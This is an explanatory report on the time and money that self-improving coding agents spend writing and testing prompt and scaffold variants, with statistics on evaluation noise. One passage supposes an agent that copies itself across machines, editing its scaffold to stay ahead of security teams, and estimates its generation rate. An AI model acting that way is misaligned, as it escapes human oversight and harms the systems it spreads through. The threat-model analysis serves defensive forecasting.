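# Why testing variants, not writing them, limits how fast AI agents can evolve their own prompts and scaffolds

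## How agents evolve their own prompts and scaffolds

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions, such as reading files, running commands and correcting its own mistakes. The model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent through the software and written instructions around it, which engineers call the scaffold, or harness. The scaffold includes the prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), the tools the model may call, a store of notes from earlier work, and the control code that determines what happens after each reply. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold.

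Changing θ requires training, which is slow and expensive, while changing Σ only involves editing text, which language models do well. Over the past few years researchers have therefore built agents that keep their weights fixed but rewrite their own prompts and code, try out the new versions and build further on some of them.

### A small coding agent

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) uses about the smallest scaffold that is still useful, a system prompt and a loop. The model writes a solution to a programming problem, the loop runs the unit tests (short programs that check the solution's output), and if a test fails, the model gets one more try. A variant is a version of this agent edited by a diff, which is a list of lines to delete and lines to add. A diff might raise the number of retries from one to three, or add an instruction to the prompt to list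 awkward inputs before writing any code.

These edits can improve an agent's performance. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the fixed model, the original scaffold solved 81.2% of 100 held-back problems from HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises. Across twelve searches by Darzi and colleagues, the returned variants solved an average of 87.0%. On Polyglot, a harder set of exercises in six programming languages, the share solved rose from 22.0% to 28.4%.

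*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says an agent evolves only if a change to the agent persists and affects how it handles later work. The retry inside the loop doesn't meet this definition, because when a test fails and the model repairs its solution, only the solution changes.

### The loop, step by step

Much of the later work uses the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) as a baseline. The system started from an agent nearly as simple as the one above. That agent had a fixed model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

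A cycle begins with the choice of a parent, the version to edit next. At the start there is only the original. Later there are many, and always taking the top scorer is risky, because a mediocre version may contain the idea that a better one needs. Zhang and colleagues drew parents at random, with weights that favour high scores and penalise versions that already have many working children. If α is the share of tasks a version solves and n the number of its working children, its weight is

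w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

A version that solves half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children gets 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to be selected.

Next a model writes the edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, OpenAI's o1 read the log of a task that the parent agent had failed and described a single improvement, worded like a request on a software project's issue tracker. The parent then carried out that request on its own code. The model that writes variants (the proposer) can differ from the model that runs tasks under them (the executor). In the Polyglot experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and o3-mini ran the tasks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, note that teams often pick a cheaper model as the executor because it handles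 far more calls.

The edits are recognisable software engineering. One let the agent replace a specific string in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Others made the agent produce several solutions and had a second model pick the best. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, also lists an edit that added a record of past attempts and why they failed.

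The next step is to check that the new version runs at all. An agent that breaks its own editing tool can't solve coding tasks or produce further versions. Compiling the code catches some of these failures, and Zhang and colleagues also gave each new version ten tasks to see whether it could still edit a codebase. In their main experiment, only 51.3% could.

Survivors go on to proper testing. A task run is one attempt by one variant at one task, ending in a score, and an evaluation is all the task runs that go into judging a variant. What the evaluation is meant to estimate is the variant's fitness, its expected score over the tasks that matter:

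F(v) = E[s(v, q)],

where q is a task from the relevant population and s(v, q) is the score of variant v on it, for instance 1 for solved and 0 for failed. The expectation covers the model's own randomness too, since the same agent can solve a problem on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Nobody observes F directly. The average over a few dozen task runs is an estimate of it, and a variant can score well because it is good or because it was lucky.

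Testing M variants on N tasks takes M × N task runs. In one arm of Darzi and colleagues' experiment, each search tested the original scaffold and 176 child variants on 48 HumanEval+ problems each. That took 8,496 task runs for an agent whose whole design fits in a short paragraph.

Last, the system keeps or discards the variant. The simplest rule is to replace the current agent only if the variant is good enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead archives every variant that can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The lineage of the best agent in its main experiment, meaning the chain of variants that led to it, included two that scored below their parents.

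Zhang and colleagues repeated the cycle for 80 new agents. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. It reached only 23.0% when they dropped the archive and always edited the latest working version, 39.7% when they always edited the best scorer, and 39.0% when the original agent did all the editing. That last comparison supports the idea that a better coding agent is also better at editing itself. The exact gaps are somewhat uncertain because the repeat runs that Zhang and colleagues report are on Polyglot, where three runs of the full method averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

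### From prompt evolution to self-editing agents

Attempts to build programs that improve themselves long predate language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could write new problem-solving rules for itself, but according to a survey by Ren and colleagues, it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove bad rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving that the change raised its expected future reward. Such proofs are infeasible for real systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named for its replacement of proof with experiment, instead needs the resources to test its changes.

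The first work with language models evolved only the prompt. *Promptbreeder* (Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues, 2023) kept a population of prompts, had a model write mutated versions, scored them on example problems and let the better ones reproduce. It also evolved the instructions for mutating prompts. *EvoPrompt*, from the same year, used a language model to carry out the mutation and crossover steps of standard evolutionary algorithms.

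In 2024, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune widened the target to whole agents with *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS). In ADAS, a fixed "meta-agent" writes new agents in code, tests them against a benchmark and uses the results to write the next ones. Gödel Agent (2024) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA (April 2025), instead let the agent improve itself, as did the Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025) with its archive of agents.

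By August 2026 there were enough of these systems for Zhou and colleagues to sort them by how they search. Several extend the archive idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, on the grounds that a version's own score is a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Group-Evolving Agents, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), takes two parents at a time and pools their patches and logs before proposing a change. In others, such as SICA, the agent repeatedly revises its own codebase, building on the changes retained from earlier rounds. Self-Harness and HarnessFix look for recurring failures in execution logs and write narrow repairs for them. HarnessBank recombines parts of successful scaffolds. AgentDevel works more like a software company's release process, weighing the cases a candidate newly solves against the ones it newly breaks.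 Other systems, such as TTHE, alter the scaffold during use, based on logs that don't show whether the task succeeded. In commercial products, Zhou and colleagues found a preference for changes people can inspect, such as stored notes, skills and editable scaffold code.

Most of the self-editing coding agents still use task results to guide the search. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "evaluate-and-select".

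### Generation time and the costs of a cycle

In biology, generation time is roughly the interval between the birth of parents and the birth of their offspring. For these agents, it is the time taken to write variants, test them and choose which to build on. If the steps happen one after another, generation time is the sum of their durations. If a system tests ten variants in parallel, it lasts until the last result needed for the choice arrives.

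Each cycle takes elapsed time, computing time and money, and elapsed time can change independently of the other two. Fifty task runs on fifty machines finish far sooner than fifty on one machine, yet they use about as much computing time and cost about as much. In one search by Fu and colleagues, an open model from the Qwen3 family ran the tasks, and the search took 6.7 hours, 224 hours of processor time and $34. A second search with the same number of steps used o3-mini instead and took under 5 hours and only 42 hours of processor time, but cost $150. Which search is preferable depends on which resource is scarce. A laboratory with a large budget may care only about elapsed time, while an agent with a few rented machines could run short of computing time or money first. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run was both long and expensive, taking about two weeks and costing about $22,000.

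### The claim that testing sets the pace

Fu and colleagues identify the evaluation of candidate edits as "the main runtime bottleneck" in this kind of search. When testing takes much longer than writing, faster writing saves little time. Suppose writing a variant takes 5 minutes and testing it takes 55. Writing it instantly would cut the generation from 60 minutes to 55, while halving the test time would cut it to 32.5.

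A long test phase supports the claim only if the tests are necessary, and the evidence on that is less settled. ELITE, a method from Ren, Rong and colleagues, merges edits after inspecting their code and runs no benchmark tasks during the search. It raised an agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro, where the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%. Testing could also take most of the time in a search that mainly lacks good ideas, in which case faster tests would mostly just reject bad variants sooner.

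The time needed to test variants matters for forecasts about agents that copy themselves. Such an agent might spread from machine to machine, editing its scaffold as it goes, while security teams study it and block what it does. How well it stays ahead of them depends partly on how many generations it can complete before they respond. If they need a week, a single lineage could go through about 2,000 generations at 5 minutes each, which is roughly what writing alone might take. At 8 hours each, with testing included, it would go through 21. A forecast based only on how fast a model can rewrite a prompt would therefore overestimate the number of generations by a factor of about 100.

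Neither number is a prediction. A generation is only an opportunity to improve, and around half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's child agents were too broken to use. Researchers also supervised the measured systems and scored them with a benchmark. A lineage in the wild would probably have no benchmark, so selection might depend on which copies keep running. Defenders can run the same kind of loop on their own tools, but they would also have to test the results.

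## What it costs to write a variant and to test one

Fu and colleagues measured the money and CPU time needed to write and test scaffold variants in the same search system. Writing a variant cost $0.12 and took 0.186 CPU hours. Testing it on 50 Polyglot exercises cost $6.00 and took 2.6 CPU hours. Testing therefore cost about 50 times as much as writing and took about 14 times as much CPU time.

GPT-5-mini wrote the edits and o3-mini ran the tasks, so part of the gap reflects how the models differ in price and speed. The cost of writing is also somewhat uncertain, because the table's caption gives it "per task, averaged across 50 tasks, using gpt-5.4", but the row lists GPT-5-mini. If a complete edit cost fifty times the printed amount, writing would be as expensive as testing.

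One search with o3-mini made 20 edits and cost $86.80 in total, including $15.70 for a judge model that compared variants by reading their code. Writing can't have cost $6.00 per edit, because 20 edits would then have cost $120, more than the whole search. At $0.12 per edit, writing would have cost $2.40, which leaves $68.70 for testing, or about $29 for every dollar of writing. By the same calculation, testing took about 15 times as much processor time as writing.

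That testing bill works out to $3.40 per variant, well below the $6.00 in the table. Some variants may have failed an initial check on four tasks and skipped the rest, but most probably took the full test, since the processor time was 2.7 hours per variant. It is therefore safer to estimate that testing a variant costs 30 to 50 times as much as writing one, rather than a flat 50.

Dividing the full test by 50 shows where the gap comes from. One task run cost $0.12, the same as one edit, and took about 3 minutes of processor time against the edit's 11. This makes sense, because writing a scaffold variant is itself a coding task that an agent carries out in a codebase. If N is the number of task runs in an evaluation, c the cost of one task run and e the cost of one edit, then the ratio of testing to writing is

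R = N × c / e.

With c and e both at $0.12, R equals N, which is 50. An edit takes as much processor time as 3.6 task runs, so R measured in processor time drops to 14. Testing takes more money and processor time than editing because each edit needs dozens of task runs, even though a single run costs the same as an edit and takes less processor time.

### What fills a task run

A task run starts with a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system that keeps the agent from damaging anything outside it. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on ELITE, each task got its own container with a fresh agent process and the right version of the code. The agent then works in a loop in which the model replies with a command, the sandbox runs it, and the output goes back to the model with the next request. When the agent stops, the benchmark's tests decide the score. For Polyglot, the evaluation software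 keeps the agent's solution files, restores the original test files and runs the test command for the task's language.

Running the tests can be the quickest part of a task run. In one run that Ren and colleagues recorded, on the code of the web browser Qutebrowser, the agent ran 141 test cases in 0.90 seconds. Waiting for the model's replies usually takes much longer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long command-line tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis or reproducing an experiment, with a three-hour limit per task. Agents spent between 48% and 76% of each run waiting for the model to answer, depending on the model.

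A run's length depends on how many steps it takes and how long each step lasts, and models differ widely in both. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task but took 141 seconds per step, while MiniMax M3 needed 218 steps but took 23 seconds per step. That works out to about 136 minutes per task for hy4 and 84 for MiniMax M3. A variant that saves steps can therefore be quick to test even with a slow model, while one that adds a round of checking lengthens every run.

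Improving an agent can make it more expensive to test. Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents found by the Darwin Gödel Machine cost more to run than the original one, although some expensive agents performed worse than cheaper ones. An edit that makes an agent write several solutions and pick the best may raise its score, but it also adds the expense of generating the extra solutions to every test of that agent and of any descendant that keeps the feature.

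Slow runs add to the wait. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the median successful run took 57 minutes, but 21% of successes took more than two hours. Failures can last even longer, because the software sends an agent back to work if it wrongly claims to have finished. Testing one variant once on all 77 tasks could take up to 231 hours of agent time, or three hours per task.

Researchers can reduce this with a stricter time limit. In their experiments on TerminalBench, another set of command-line tasks, Fu and colleagues stopped every run after at most 30 minutes. But a time limit also changes what the test measures. Li and colleagues calculate that a one-hour limit would have moved hy4 from fourth place to ninth. A short limit likewise favours scaffold variants that finish quickly over those that work more slowly but solve more tasks in the end.

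### Prompt edits take seconds, scaffold edits take minutes

Editing a prompt can take a single model call, in which the proposer receives the current prompt, perhaps with some examples of failures, and returns a new one. In Fu and colleagues' system, each call to the judge covered the source files of two agents, took about 15 seconds and cost $0.044. A prompt is usually shorter than those files, so rewriting one should take seconds, or a minute or two if the model reasons at length first.

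Editing a scaffold takes a series of model calls. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes an improvement reads the log of a failed task, the agent's code, its attempted solution, the hidden tests and their results. The agent then has to find the relevant files in its own codebase, change them and check its work. The first agent had to write out the entire file again even to change one line.

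Ren and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes for each edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine and ELITE, and up to 60 in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. ELITE completed ten generations in an average of 4.90 hours, or 29 minutes per generation. Most of each generation is spent on two rounds of editing. Several agents first write edits in parallel, and then one agent merges the best parts. If the rounds take about equally long, each lasts around 15 minutes. This estimate and the 11 minutes of processor time that Fu and colleagues measured suggest that a typical scaffold edit takes 10 to 15 minutes. The earlier figure of 2,000 generations a week assumed 5 minutes per generation, which is optimistic for scaffolds even without testing.

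Many edits also produce nothing useful. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents were too broken to use, so a working variant cost roughly twice as much to write as a single edit. ELITE did better in the one run for which Ren and colleagues give details, where 41 of 48 exploratory edits passed the automatic checks and six of the seven rejections were false alarms.

Because prompt edits are so quick, the ratio of testing time to writing time, R, can be much larger for prompts than for scaffolds. If a prompt edit takes 15 seconds and the agent then needs 2.6 hours of processor time for 50 Polyglot tasks, testing takes more than 600 times as long as writing. The ratio also depends on the tasks. Many prompts are for questions that a model answers in one call. Running one of these tasks takes about as long as an edit, so R falls to roughly N, the number of tasks.

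### Three searches on the same server

Ren and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and ELITE from the same starting agent and on the same server. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, was both proposer and executor. The table below shows the resources each search used. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. The times per attempted edit are the inverses of the reported rates of 0.58, 3.77 and 16.35 edits per hour.

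| System | Task runs during search | Elapsed time | Time per attempted edit | Tokens (estimate) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 43.15 hours | 103 minutes | 2,900 million | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 15.66 hours | 16 minutes | 2,100 million | $30 |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.90 hours | 3.7 minutes | 80 million | $8 |

ELITE's 3.7 minutes and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 103 minutes measure different things, so the gap between them is not the time testing adds. ELITE writes up to seven edits at the same time, so 3.7 minutes is the average interval between edits and a poor guide to how long any one edit takes. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote one edit at a time, with the 30-minute limit, so at least 73 of its 103 minutes went on other work, mostly testing. On that basis, testing took about 70% of the elapsed time or more.

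The settings also explain much of the difference in elapsed time between the two systems that tested their variants. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 2.8 times as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine to make almost the same number of task runs. It ran up to eight tasks in parallel, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine had 2.5 times as many workers, 20, shared between editing and testing. In a second comparison, using Qwen-3.7-Plus, the ratio of elapsed times was also about 2.5. The stopping rules differed too, since the two testing systems were limited to roughly 800 task runs and ELITE stopped after ten generations.

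Tokens are a better measure of the work done, because they don't depend on how many workers run in parallel. The Darwin Gödel Machine used 36 times as many tokens as ELITE, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 26 times as many. These testing systems cost only 5.6 and 3.8 times as much as ELITE, because their average token was much cheaper. Discounts for repeated text may partly explain the lower price, since an agent resends much of its history to the model at every step.

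These totals also allow a second estimate of R. ELITE spent $8 on about 80 edits, or 10 cents each. If the roughly 25 edits the Darwin Gödel Machine attempted cost the same, they came to $2.50, leaving $42.50 for 810 task runs. Testing then cost 17 times as much as writing. That is well below the 30 to 50 for Fu and colleagues, partly because the search averaged only 32 task runs per edit. Each task run cost about 5 cents, half as much as an edit. As with Fu and colleagues' figures, a run and an edit cost similar amounts, and testing is expensive because it takes many runs.

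### From $22,000 to $45

The original Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, nearly 500 times as much as the $45 rerun. The rerun cost less partly because it was a smaller job and partly because its task runs were cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $350, or $5.83 per task run. At that rate, $22,000 would cover about 3,800 task runs if nearly all of it went on testing. Counting the runs in the test procedure gives a similar number. All 80 new agents got ten tasks, and the roughly 41 that could still edit code got 50 more, for a total of 2,850 runs. The strongest agents each got a further 140 tasks, so about six such agents would account for most of the remaining runs.

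The rerun made only 810 task runs, fewer by a factor of about 4.7. Even if the whole bill counts as testing, each run cost less than 6 cents, a drop by a factor of about 105. Most of the fall in total cost therefore comes from the lower cost per run, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the agent uses.

That price varies across searches. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which presents the system that edits agents in pairs, reports that benchmark evaluation was the main cost of both that system and the Darwin Gödel Machine. A complete search cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. The table below converts the available figures to the cost of one task run. The two lowest SWE-bench Pro figures include the cost of writing edits.

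| Model running the tasks | Benchmark | Cost per task run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | $5.83 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | $6.17 | *Group-Evolving Agents* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | $2.00 | *Group-Evolving Agents* |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | SWE-bench Pro | $0.15 | Ren and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | $0.06 | Ren and colleagues |
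| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot | $1.00 | *Group-Evolving Agents* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Polyglot | $0.33 | *Group-Evolving Agents* |
| o3-mini | Polyglot | $0.12 | Fu and colleagues |
| o3-mini | Polyglot | $0.08 | Zhang and colleagues |

A task run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost slightly more than one with its predecessor Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the saving in the rerun came from switching to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much cheaper kind of model. Before any evolution, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64% of a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a similarly simple scaffold, had started at 20% in the 2025 experiment, which used those same 50 tasks and some others. The cost of a given level of ability has therefore fallen steeply.

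The cost of testing also depends on the benchmark. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, a SWE-bench task cost about six times as much as a Polyglot exercise for both Claude models. SWE-bench tasks involve finding and fixing a fault in a large codebase, while most Polyglot exercises need a solution in a single file. A search on Polyglot is therefore cheaper, but it tests a narrower skill.

Elapsed time fell much less than cost. The original run took about two weeks (336 hours) and the rerun took 43 hours, about an eighth as long. Fewer task runs account for a factor of 4.7, and a faster rate, about 19 task runs per hour instead of 11, accounts for the remaining 1.7. The two runs used different parallel settings, and Anthropic's rate limits may have slowed the first. Zhang and colleagues used o3-mini for Polyglot partly to avoid those limits. Even so, a fixed budget would now pay for about a hundred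 times as many task runs, but a fixed deadline would allow less than twice as many unless more of them ran in parallel.

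## How many task runs it takes to tell two variants apart

Fu and colleagues tested most variants on about 50 tasks, as did Darzi and colleagues. That gives only a rough estimate of fitness. If a variant's true success rate is 50%, its score on 50 tasks will fall between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time. A variant that is five percentage points better than its parent could easily score below it.

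### Two sources of noise

Part of the noise comes from which tasks ended up in the test, since some sets are easier than others. The rest comes from randomness in the agent's runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. If x is an agent's chance of solving a task, the variance of a single pass-or-fail score s is

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)].

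The first term measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the agent's results vary between runs of the same task. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The first term is then 1/12 and the second 1/6, so two-thirds of the variance comes from the agent's randomness.

Running the same test again reveals only prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If both always repeat their answers, the result will be 50 to 52 every time. But a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each model's number of correct answers varies from one set of questions to another with a standard deviation of 5.

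### How much the same agent varies

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs. It tested all 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. Each combination was run ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each combination, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviations would be about three times as large.

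The variation persisted even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic. Rounding differences and the way servers batch requests can still change a token. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a bug in the Django web framework matched for the first 93 tokens. Then one run searched for the relevant code in a single file, while the other searched a whole directory. The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

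These figures also show roughly how much of the total noise comes from the agent. One combination solved 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Had each run used 500 newly drawn tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. Since variances add, the agent's randomness accounts for about half of the total variance. For another combination, which solved 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the share is about a quarter.

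Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of problems that require reasoning and tools, and found a similar range (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025). Variation between runs on the same question made up 23% of the variance for GPT-5 on the easiest questions and 70% for GPT-4o on the hardest, of which it got 6.6% right.

In smaller studies, the spread between runs varied widely across benchmarks. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports four or five evaluations of the same starting agent on each of five benchmarks. The standard deviation ranged from 4.5 on τ³ to 20.8 on PinchBench, although so few repeats give only a rough estimate. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), three runs of one agent had a standard deviation of up to 6.5 points. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an expense-claim task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

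*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested coding agents on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The experiment paired three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. With three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs each.

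The programs themselves were much easier to compare. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained finished programs from scratch, the scores they checked changed by only about 0.0002. Someone searching for a better program can therefore score each candidate almost exactly, but an agent is harder to score because it produces a different program every time it runs.

### The number of runs for a given gain

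The standard error is the typical distance between a measured success rate and the true one. For a variant with success rate p, tested once on each of N tasks, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N).

At 50% success and 50 tasks, this comes to 7.1 points. If two variants A and B each get their own N tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is

SE = √((p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))/N).

The number of runs also depends on how often a verdict may be wrong. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The first condition means ignoring any measured gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in all. Setting the gain δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives

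N = 7.84 × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))/δ².

Near 50% success, the two variance terms add up to about 0.5. Detecting a 10-point gain then takes 7.84 × 0.5/0.01 = 392 runs per variant, and detecting a 5-point gain takes 1,568. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, includes a calculator based on the same kind of approximation.

With 50 runs per variant, the smallest gain that meets this standard is 28 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench Verified over its entire search, so a single edit would rarely produce a large enough gain. Detecting Darzi and colleagues' improvement on HumanEval+, from 81.2% to 87.0%, would take about 620 runs per variant, 13 times the 48 they used.

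In Fu and colleagues' system, where a run costs as much as an edit, testing a variant enough to reliably detect a 5-point gain would cost 1,568 times as much as writing it, even without counting the parent's runs.

A search can tolerate more mistakes than a scientific paper, because a bad choice wastes some time but may not ruin the result. Picking the better of two variants 90% of the time, when one is 5 points better, still takes about 330 runs of each, more than six times the usual 50.

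### Testing both variants on the same tasks

Scoring two variants on the same tasks removes much of the data noise, because a hard task lowers both scores. The variance of the difference on one task is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger when the variants tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. With pass-or-fail scores, the difference on each task is 1, 0 or −1, and only tasks where the variants disagree add to the variance. If they disagree on a fraction d of the tasks, the variance is about d when the gain is small, and the formula becomes

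N = 7.84 × d/δ².

If two variants get different results on 20% of tasks, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 627 shared tasks. That is 1,254 runs in total, compared with 3,136 if the variants run on separate tasks. Their results would differ on about 125 of the shared tasks, with the better variant succeeding on about 78 of these and the other on about 47.

Assuming 20% disagreement is reasonable for erratic agents and may be pessimistic for steadier ones. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), which corresponds to 25% disagreement near 50% success. An edited agent should resemble its parent more than two unrelated models resemble each other, so the two should disagree less often. However, the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues report for the two combinations above imply that even two identical runs would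 give different results on roughly 12% and 23% of the tasks, and pairing can't remove this disagreement.

The two variants should also be run at about the same time. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evolved scaffolds for small Qwen models on travel-planning tasks scored from 0 to 1. The score from one pass over the 48 development tasks had a standard deviation of 0.023, but an unchanged agent's score could drift by up to 0.05 from one night to another. A new variant could therefore beat its parent's old score through drift alone, and retesting the parent alongside it takes more runs.

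The formulas assume that tasks are independent, which isn't always true. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Coding benchmarks that take many tasks from one codebase could have a similar problem, and would then need more tasks than the formulas suggest.

### When to repeat a task and when to add new ones

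Suppose a variant gets B runs in total, spread equally over n tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of its average score as

Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/B,

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task. The second term depends only on the total number of runs, while the first shrinks as the number of tasks grows. New tasks are therefore better than repeats until they run out. In one example, with σ_b² five times σ_w², running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks forty times each.

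Running more tasks has less advantage over repeating fewer tasks when the variants are similar and run on the same tasks, because much of the variance between tasks cancels. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model on SWE-bench Verified, and found that data noise (from the choice of tasks) contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as prediction noise (from randomness in the model's answers). At that ratio, running 50 tasks ten times gives a standard error only about a tenth larger than running 500 tasks once. This result would be a poor guide for an edit that helps with one kind of task and hurts another, since 50 tasks might include too few of either kind.

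Repeats become necessary when the benchmark has too few tasks. Detecting a 5-point difference between two variants that disagree on 20% of tasks takes 627 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. But in Miller's example, where task difficulty is evenly spread, running every task twice cuts the variance of a variant's score by only a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because repeats don't reduce the data noise.

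The choice of tasks to repeat also matters. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a GLM-5.1 agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. More runs of the stable scenarios would add little information unless an edit changes how the agent handles them.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine full passes per agent, or 4,500 task runs. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 passes per agent, or 18,000 runs. These counts account only for prediction noise, so a comparison of this size shows which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but applying the result to other bugs requires more evidence.

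### How to spend 250 calls

Few searches can run each variant hundreds of times. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BudgetAPO, a system that evolves a prompt within a limit of 250 calls to the model that answers the questions. Each call tests one prompt on one question, so it is a very short task run. Calls to the model that writes the prompts don't count towards the limit.

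BudgetAPO first spends 16 calls testing the starting prompt, and calculates the standard deviation σ of the 16 scores. It then chooses the number of questions s for testing every prompt:

s = (σ/τ)².

Here τ is the target standard error, set to 0.10, or 10 points. The system rounds s and keeps it between 10 and 30. SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, had an average σ of 0.48, which gives about 23 questions. A test of following several instructions at once had an average σ of 0.23, which gives about five, so the system uses the minimum of 10.

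At each step, a model sees up to three questions that the current prompt failed and writes two new prompts. BudgetAPO tests both on the same s questions as before, and keeps a new prompt if it beats the current one by any amount. After the 16 probe calls and s calls for rescoring the starting prompt, each step costs 2s calls. The number of steps is therefore

T = (250 − 16 − s)/(2s), rounded down.

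With 10 questions this allows 11 steps, and with 25 it allows four. More precise tests leave fewer chances to find an improvement.

Even the larger set is far too small to confirm a gain of a few points. The rule also measures the noise in one prompt's score, but the decision depends on the difference between two prompts' scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat σ as a practical substitute, since the system can't measure the noise of prompts it hasn't written yet.

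BudgetAPO was tested three times on each combination of five models and seven benchmarks, which covered question answering, instruction following and code. Its average score was 63.52%, compared with 58.98% for the starting prompt and 61.54% for OPRO, the best of five existing methods. It had the highest average with each of the five models, leading by 1.00 to 2.72 points. Confirming these small leads took about 19,500 held-out answers per method, far more testing than finding the prompts took.

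GEPA, another prompt optimiser, returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its 105 runs at this budget, against 13% for BudgetAPO. GEPA screens new prompts on small batches and retests the promising ones on a larger set, but first it scores the starting prompt on the full validation set, which had 300 questions for five of the seven benchmarks. On those five, this first pass alone exceeds 250 calls. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, GEPA's average rose from 60.0% at 300 calls to 64.3% at 350, once the first pass fitted within the limit. GEPA's design suits larger budgets, and with Gemma-4-31B it reached 71.9% after 1,000 calls, about the same as BudgetAPO's 71.6% after 250.

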